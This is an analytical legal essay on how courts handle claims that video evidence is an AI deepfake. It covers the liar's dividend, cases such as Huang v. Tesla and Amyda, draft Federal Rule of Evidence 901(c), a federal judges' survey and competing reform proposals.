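Courts sometimes pay for a defendant's experts. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state must provide a psychiatrist to a defendant who can't afford one if his sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial, and many lower courts have applied the same principle to other kinds of expert. Iowa's rules of criminal procedure also let defendants who can't afford necessary witnesses ask for them at public expense. But the defendant has to show that he needs the expert. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the Supreme Court found no due process violation in a trial judge's refusal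 to fund fingerprint and ballistics experts, because the defendant had offered little more than assertions that they would be useful.

Together with *Amyda*, this could trap an innocent defendant. He needs a specific reason to suspect the video before the court will pay for an expert, but he may need the expert to find that reason. Judges could avoid this by requiring less to fund an examination than to exclude a video, since funding an examination doesn't deprive the jury of any evidence. If a defendant swears he did not do what the video shows, and police have no device or file history, he has arguably said enough to justify a few hours of an examiner's time.

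### Earlier attempts at the deepfake defence

The deepfake defence is the claim that AI made a damaging recording. Some people who make this claim are telling the truth. Others are lying about a genuine recording, and they benefit from public knowledge that fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. It should grow as AI generators improve.

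A well-known early example is the civil case *Huang v. Tesla*. Walter Huang died in California in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. His family sued and wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements, including his claim at a 2016 conference that Tesla's cars could already drive more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes.

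They did not show that this recording was one of them. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument deeply troubling, because it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then disown it. She tentatively ordered a limited deposition so that the family's lawyers could ask Musk whether he had made the statements. This solution was sensible and inexpensive, and required no forensic examination. A judge in a criminal case can't use it, because a defendant like Amyda does not have to answer questions.

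Lawyers tried similar arguments in prosecutions over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In separate trials, lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin suggested that video evidence might have been manipulated or created with AI. Both men were convicted. Their cases are weak evidence of how well the argument would work elsewhere, because the attack is among the most heavily filmed crimes in history. Someone who wanted to fake one man's presence would have had to alter security footage, police body camera recordings and other rioters' phone videos consistently, whereas the victim in *Amyda* had one clip.

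### The same question in Canada

Canadian courts have seen few cases involving deepfakes. Most are criminal cases in which the defence says that real evidence is fake, according to Emily Hazlett, a class action lawyer interviewed in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026). Mach adds that Canada has no reported civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Hazlett warns against taking "false comfort" from the lack of reported cases, because a successful deepfake goes undetected.

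Mach defines the deepfake defence as the accusation that credible evidence is fabricated. That definition assumes the evidence is genuine, but when a defendant first makes the claim, the judge does not know whether the defendant is lying or is the victim of a forgery. A judge who begins by treating the claim as a trick will be unfair to defendants who are telling the truth.

Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, told Mach that Canadian law makes admission too easy. The Canada Evidence Act, as amended in 2000, presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly. Many deepfakes would meet that standard. Friedman said a court first asks whether an item is technically a photograph, admits it if so, and then considers how much weight it deserves.

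The criticism is right that a presumption based on the storage system is useless against fabrication, since a phone that works perfectly will store a fake as faithfully as a real recording. But the Act's presumption concerns the integrity of the stored file and mainly serves to satisfy the best-evidence rule. A separate section puts the burden of proving authenticity on whoever offers the item, who needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what they claim, nearly the same threshold as Iowa's. A Canadian prosecutor with the evidence from *Amyda* would therefore still need the victim's testimony, and it would probably be enough.

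Both countries' rules treat whether a copy matches the file it came from and whether that file records a real event as separate questions. Amyda's lawyer treated them as one.

### Arguing fakery to a jury without evidence

Even after a judge admits a video, the opposing lawyer can try to persuade the jury that it is fake, but American courts limit how. Lawyers' statements are not evidence, and in closing arguments lawyers must keep to the evidence the jury has heard and reasonable inferences from it. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, also forbid lawyers to allude at trial to anything that admissible evidence will not support.

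Criminal defence lawyers have more freedom than this may suggest. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence may point out what the prosecution has failed to prove. In a case like *Amyda*, a lawyer could properly tell jurors that police never found the phone, that no witness knows who made the file, and that no expert examined the original. But the lawyer could not properly claim, without evidence, that AI made the video.

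The difference is real but easy to exploit. Jurors in 2026 have seen plenty of generated video, and a lawyer who dwells on the missing phone may make them think of AI without mentioning it. A judge can tell the jury to decide only on the evidence, but can't make them forget what they already know. Barring the argument altogether would also be wrong, because the missing file history is a genuine weakness and an innocent defendant would need to raise it.

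A prosecutor's best protection is to address the weakness before the defence does. If the victim has already explained how she received the video and what she recognised in it that no photograph had shown, the jury will have an answer when the defence raises it.

### Whether the claim works

The largest test of the liar's dividend concerns politicians. For *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and then read hypothetical responses from the politician, some of which falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. When participants had only read about the scandal, these false claims raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. The claims were largely ineffective when participants had watched a video of the scandal.

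This is reassuring for anyone who relies on eyewitness video, but it may be out of date. The study was published online in February 2024, so its participants had no experience of the realistic video generators that came later. In Grohmann and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which did use video, a false deepfake claim still worked better than an apology. The two studies compared different things, so the newer result doesn't prove that video has lost its protection, though we would expect such a result if the protection were weakening.

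Neither study involved jurors. Unlike the voters surveyed, jurors hear sworn testimony and have to explain their decision to eleven other people. In Amyda's trial, they could watch the victim describe her own room, while survey respondents had no such witness to weigh against a politician's denial. But jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, so a claim that shifts opinion only slightly might be enough to prevent a conviction.

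An experiment could measure this directly by showing mock juries the same trial with a genuine video and varying only whether the defence lawyer suggests AI, points out the missing phone, or does neither. Researchers would then repeat the experiment with a fabricated video. They need both versions to tell whether an argument helps jurors recognise a fake, which would raise acquittals mainly when the video is fabricated, or only makes them more suspicious of any video.

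## Draft Federal Rule 901(c): who must prove that a video is real

The jury would probably have seen the video of Max Amyda even if his lawyer had found evidence that AI made it. Draft Rule 901(c), a possible amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence, would make that less certain in federal courts. Once an opponent produced real evidence that AI had fabricated a recording, the party offering the recording would have to persuade the judge that it was authentic.

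The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied deepfakes since 2023 but has not proposed the draft for adoption. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, gives the draft's text as of May 2026.

### How the draft works

Under the draft, a party who objects that generative AI fabricated an item, "in whole or in part", must first present evidence sufficient to support that finding. Proponents already have to meet the same low threshold under Rule 901(a). The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find fabrication. If not, the ordinary rules apply.

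If a reasonable juror could find that the video was fabricated, the proponent must show the judge that it is "more likely than not authentic". The judge then weighs the evidence, including the credibility of witnesses, and excludes the video if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the judge admits the video, the opponent can present the evidence of fabrication again to the jury.

The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial, although a judge can excuse late notice. In a memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, considered a fixed 30-day deadline. He preferred a flexible one because people discover signs of fakery at unpredictable times. Notice is especially useful for eyewitness video because finding the filmer or getting a platform's records can take months. Some disputes must be resolved sooner.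 *Deepfakes in Court* discusses a hypothetical presidential candidate who asks a judge to stop an opponent's disinformation in the weeks before an election.

It is unclear how much evidence the opponent would need. The committee's explanatory note rules out a "broad claim of 'deepfake'", but it doesn't discuss a sworn denial. Suppose a man testifies, "I was never in that room." One witness's testimony is normally enough to support a finding, so a judge could hold that he has met the threshold. Anyone willing to swear to a denial could then force the proponent to prove authenticity. But if a denial is not enough, an innocent person who can't afford an expert may have nothing else to offer. A criminal defendant could make the denial at low risk, because Rule 104(d) lets defendants testify on a preliminary question without being cross-examined about the rest of the case.

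A consumer tool could also supply the evidence, even if its result is wrong. In November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a real photograph of himself watching football with his father. He had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy, and OpenAI's verification tool flagged the picture as AI, according to *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026). A judge might well accept such a result as enough to require an answer from the proponent, who could then produce the unblurred original. Google's checking website, by contrast, can miss fakes. It recognises only those made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), so it would not help an opponent challenge a fake made with any other tool.

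The draft covers only generative AI. The law professor Rebecca Delfino persuaded the committee to use this term because "artificial intelligence" alone could expose footage to challenge if someone had merely sharpened it or software had transcribed it. But the draft would not apply to fakes made in other ways, to staged scenes, or to real footage of a different event. An opponent might prove that a clip was fabricated, using evidence like the old photograph that exposed the Evin Prison video, and still have to show that AI was responsible.

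### Why recognition would usually not be enough

Under Rule 901(a), a witness can authenticate a recording by recognising a person, voice or place in it. According to the committee's note, this kind of testimony "will not ordinarily" meet the draft's higher standard, because a good deepfake can fool people who know its subject well.

*Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Virginia, shows the difference. The plaintiff said the voice in a recorded phone call was the defendant's, and the defendant called it a deepfake. The court held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra thinks this was not enough. If the defendant had produced evidence of fabrication, the judge would have had to ask how likely the witness was to mistake a cloned voice for the defendant's. If that was almost as likely as recognising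 the real voice, the identification would be weak evidence that the recording was real.

The note is too broad, though, if judges apply it to every witness with knowledge. Someone who only recognises the street in a video can be fooled by a fake made from a photograph of that street, but someone who saw the event can compare the video with their memory of details such as who fell first. Eyewitnesses can misremember or lie, but a forger can't make a stranger remember something that didn't happen. Judges should therefore treat eyewitnesses differently, as the word "ordinarily" allows.

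### One protest video under both rules

Suppose a woman sues a city in federal court, alleging that a police officer broke her wrist with a baton at a protest. An anonymous account sent her a 40-second clip of the blow through a messaging app and then disappeared. The app removed the metadata. A friend who marched with her recognises the street and her clothes but was looking the other way when the blow fell. The officer denies hitting her.

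Under current law, the friend's testimony would probably be enough for the judge to admit the clip. The jury would then see it, along with any evidence the city had against it. The city might have an expert who says that the baton passes through the strap of a bag, and duty records that place the officer two streets away.

Under the draft, nothing changes if the city only points out that AI can make such videos. But if the city gives notice of its expert and its duty records, the woman must persuade the judge that the clip is more likely than not genuine. Suppose that after seeing the city's evidence, the judge thinks the clip is 40 percent likely to be genuine, which is odds of 0.67 to 1. The friend's recognition adds little because a forger with pictures of the march could get the street and clothes right. If recognition is 1.2 times as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake, the odds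 rise to 0.8 to 1, or 44 percent, and the judge excludes the clip.

The woman's lawyer then obtains footage from another officer's body camera. The crowd hides the blow, but the baton goes up and the woman falls at the same moments as in the clip. If that match is 10 times as likely with a genuine clip as with a fake one, the odds that the clip is genuine rise to 8 to 1.

| City's evidence | Woman's evidence | Judge's estimate that the clip is genuine | Current law | Draft rule |
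|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Friend | Not needed | Jury sees it | Jury sees it |
| Expert and duty records | Friend | 44% | Jury sees it | Judge excludes it |
| Expert and duty records | Friend and body camera | 89% | Jury sees it | Jury sees it |

The two rules produce different results only in the middle row. If judges faced 100 clips like that one and their estimates were accurate, the draft would keep 56 fakes from juries, along with 44 genuine videos. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how well jurors would have told them apart. Capra argues that judges will do better than jurors because they see the problem repeatedly. But judges and lawyers did no better than anyone else in the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, and judges rarely learn whether their rulings on videos were right.

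The filmer's absence would hurt the woman more under the draft, but the draft would also give her a new way to use what the filmer told her. The rules of evidence, except those on privilege, don't bind judges when they decide preliminary questions. The judge could therefore read the messages in which the filmer described where they had stood, even if the hearsay rule kept those messages from the jury. An unsworn message from a vanished account would carry little weight, but details matching the body camera footage might help.

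The draft could disadvantage criminal defendants most. Suppose a bystander's clip shows someone else committing the crime, and the judge thinks it is 40 percent likely to be genuine. That likelihood ought to be enough to create reasonable doubt. But if prosecutors had met the draft's first requirement, the judge would have to exclude the clip, because the draft makes no exception for evidence that favours the accused.

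### Why the committee has waited

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now. According to Furman's report, the main reason was that courts have had to deal with possible deepfakes in few cases.

Capra had made a good case for publishing the draft for comment anyway. He had previously found no reported cases, but his April memorandum described several. In one, *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino claimed that someone had inserted speech into footage of his encounter with its security staff, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The judge watched the footage, considered a forensic analyst's report and a police administrator's declaration, and found no sign of alteration. Capra thought a clear threshold might have saved effort, although a judge would still have had to look at the jolt to apply it.

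He also pointed out that rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had approved the draft for comment in May, the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028. The committee could have withdrawn the draft after the comment period if deepfakes had still been rare. Furman describes the plan as keeping a rule "ready to go without delay", but the rule would still have to go through public comment and the later approvals. If fakes started appearing in large numbers, courts would probably have to rely on the existing rules for more than two years.

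The committee also relied on the Federal Judicial Center's survey of judges. In January 2026 the center invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialist courts, to take part. It received 931 responses, a response rate of 45 percent. Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item in one of their cases as a deepfake. Over 2024 and 2025 combined, ten of them had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the 15 had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

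When handling these challenges, eight judges had required some initial showing from the challenger and nine had not. (Two judges who skipped the earlier question answered this one.) Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82 percent said they would require a showing, and 679 described what they would require. About 42 percent of these wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35 percent would accept an argument giving a reason for suspicion. Only 3 percent would require expert evidence. The draft would therefore be stricter than many judges would be on their own, at least if judges read it as ruling out argument without evidence.

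Of the judges with no experience of a challenge, 55 percent wanted the rules amended, compared with 5 of the 15 who had experience. The second group is too small to show that judges who meet the problem find it manageable. If three more of the 15 had wanted the rules amended, support would have been almost equal in the two groups.

### What the survey can miss

The survey counted challenges, so, like reported rulings, it leaves out fabricated videos that nobody suspected. It does include false accusations against genuine ones.

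More than half of the judges did not respond, and those who had dealt with a deepfake may have been more inclined to answer. The survey also left out state courts, where *Mendones*, *Amyda* and *Matter of M.S.* all arose. Erica Yew, a state judge in California, told NBC News that she thinks AI-generated or modified evidence is much more common than public reports suggest. She knew of no central place where courts could record such cases. Her view is an impression rather than a count, and a central register would be an inexpensive way to get better data.

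A better test would examine a random sample of video exhibits from closed cases, including those that nobody challenged. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article appears in the committee's agenda book, considers inspecting the original phone or computer the only consistently reliable method when authenticity is seriously disputed. Access to the devices would be difficult to get, and eyewitness clips from unknown phones would be the hardest to include.

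Deepfakes are common outside court. Furman disclosed that a social media video depicted him as a maniacal Nazi, as Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reports. But a video made to mock a judge is weak evidence of how often litigants submit fakes, because lying to a court has much more serious consequences.

### The October symposium and the stalled project

The committee postponed further decisions to study the survey and hear from litigators and technologists (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). It scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed and how to make it workable (Lawyers for Civil Justice, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*).

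The symposium was also to cover draft Rule 707, which concerns evidence that everyone agrees was produced by AI, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. Under the rule, such evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony if it were offered without an expert witness.

On 16 October IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could make it harder for US courts to establish whether recordings are genuine. OpenAI said courts may have no reliable way to spot them. This seems a good reason to strengthen the rules, but it also exposes a weakness in the draft, which requires the opponent to produce evidence of fabrication before the proponent has to prove anything. As fakes improve, experts will find fewer flaws in them, and fewer opponents will be able to meet that requirement. The draft would then give the least protection against the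 best fakes, unless judges accepted alibis and sworn denials as enough evidence.

By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Critics worried about the burden on litigators and whether rulemaking could keep up with the technology. There was also disagreement about how to define AI. The title of *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* had already described the draft as a precaution.

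### Keep the existing rules

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. The committee gave the best reason for this view in 2024, when it noted that federal courts had handled forgeries for years under the existing rules (Law360, *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). Courts already expected people who alleged hacking to offer some proof.

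*Amyda* supports this view, since Iowa's courts rejected a speculative objection without any special rule. Justice Edward Mansfield, who wrote the Iowa Supreme Court's opinion, also serves as liaison between the evidence committee and the federal committee that oversees it. Edward Cheng, whose essay appears in the agenda book, adds that jurors overrate eyewitness identifications too, and that courts generally address this with cross-examination, experts and jury instructions.

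Capra replies that *Amyda* was an easy case because the defence had no evidence, and that under the existing rules even good evidence of fakery would rarely keep a video out. He also expects deepfakes to fool jurors for a long time before jurors learn to distrust recordings. This is the strongest argument for the draft.

### Weigh the harm a fake would do

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, would also require the opponent to show first that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the item. The proponent would then have to show that the item's probative value "outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the challenger. The two have urged the committee to act, and NAPCO credits their proposal with placing burdens on both parties and the court.

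The balancing test has the advantage of taking account of the stakes. Suppose two clips are each 60 percent likely to be genuine. One shows a defendant at a bus stop where phone records already place him, and the other shows him confessing to murder. The draft rule would admit both. Under the test, a judge could admit the first and exclude the second, because a 40 percent chance that the confession video is fake is alarming. The test could also help the criminal defendant whose bystander clip the draft rule would exclude.

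The drawback is that rulings are hard to predict, since two careful judges could agree on every fact about a video and still rule differently. A video's probative value depends on whether it is real, so the judge still has to estimate how likely that is, then weigh that value against a harm that can't be measured on the same scale.

### Let the judge decide

Delfino has proposed that judges, not juries, decide whether disputed audiovisual evidence is authentic. The judge would settle the question before trial, and jurors would treat an admitted video as real. This would protect jurors from a fake confession that might influence them even after a warning. It would also keep lawyers from exploiting the liar's dividend, because they could not raise again a deepfake claim that the judge had rejected.

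The proposal matters most when ordinary checks fail. Delfino (2025) warned in her submission to the committee that checking metadata may not be enough to detect AI manipulation. But in a case like *Amyda*, the verdict may depend almost entirely on whether the video is real. A judge who told jurors to accept it as real would be deciding much of the verdict for them, and a criminal defendant would have a strong constitutional objection. Draft Rule 901(c) avoids this problem because the judge decides only whether the jury sees the video.

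### Accept a specific reason for doubt

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would apply a stricter test once the opponent had an "articulable basis" for suspicion, meaning a specific reason but not necessarily proof that could support a finding. In *Amyda*, naming a former partner who had editing skills and pictures of the room would probably have been enough.

This would help people who need the other side's files before they can prove anything. In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 case in California, a defendant asked to inspect the original wiretap equipment, claiming the recordings had been altered or made with AI. The judge refused and left him to argue the point to the jury. The draft rule would not have entitled him to an inspection either, and without one he might never have met its first requirement.

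A low trigger also makes it easy to delay a case. Almost every eyewitness clip has passed through someone's hands, and a rich opponent could find a reason to question most of them. The standard would work best if an opponent with a specific reason for doubt were entitled to information, such as the original file, but the proponent had to prove authenticity only when there was evidence of fabrication.

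### What states have done

State courts can act before the federal committee does. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court demanded more from the proponent even though the opponent had not offered the kind of evidence the draft would require. Judge Singas, dissenting, quoted the federal draft as a better approach and cited Maryland and Colorado decisions that refused to impose stricter authentication requirements based only on speculation about fakery. Policymakers in New York, California and Texas are also considering measures, according to an article in the agenda book.

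A 2025 Louisiana law instead requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it to a court. Lawyers can question a client and ask for the phone before anyone has spent money on experts. The law would not have covered the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who had no lawyer. It could also lead a cautious lawyer to leave out a genuine clip from an anonymous filmer without a judge ever knowing.

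Even without a new law, judges can ask where an item of evidence came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it, and what corroborates it. In a published guide, the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute tell judges to ask these questions, which are particularly useful when the other side is absent. Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to a courthouse, where a judge would sign a restraining order. Courts often issue the first such order before hearing the accused person. Nobody would be there to present the evidence of fabrication that a rule like 901(c) requires, so the judge would have to raise the question.
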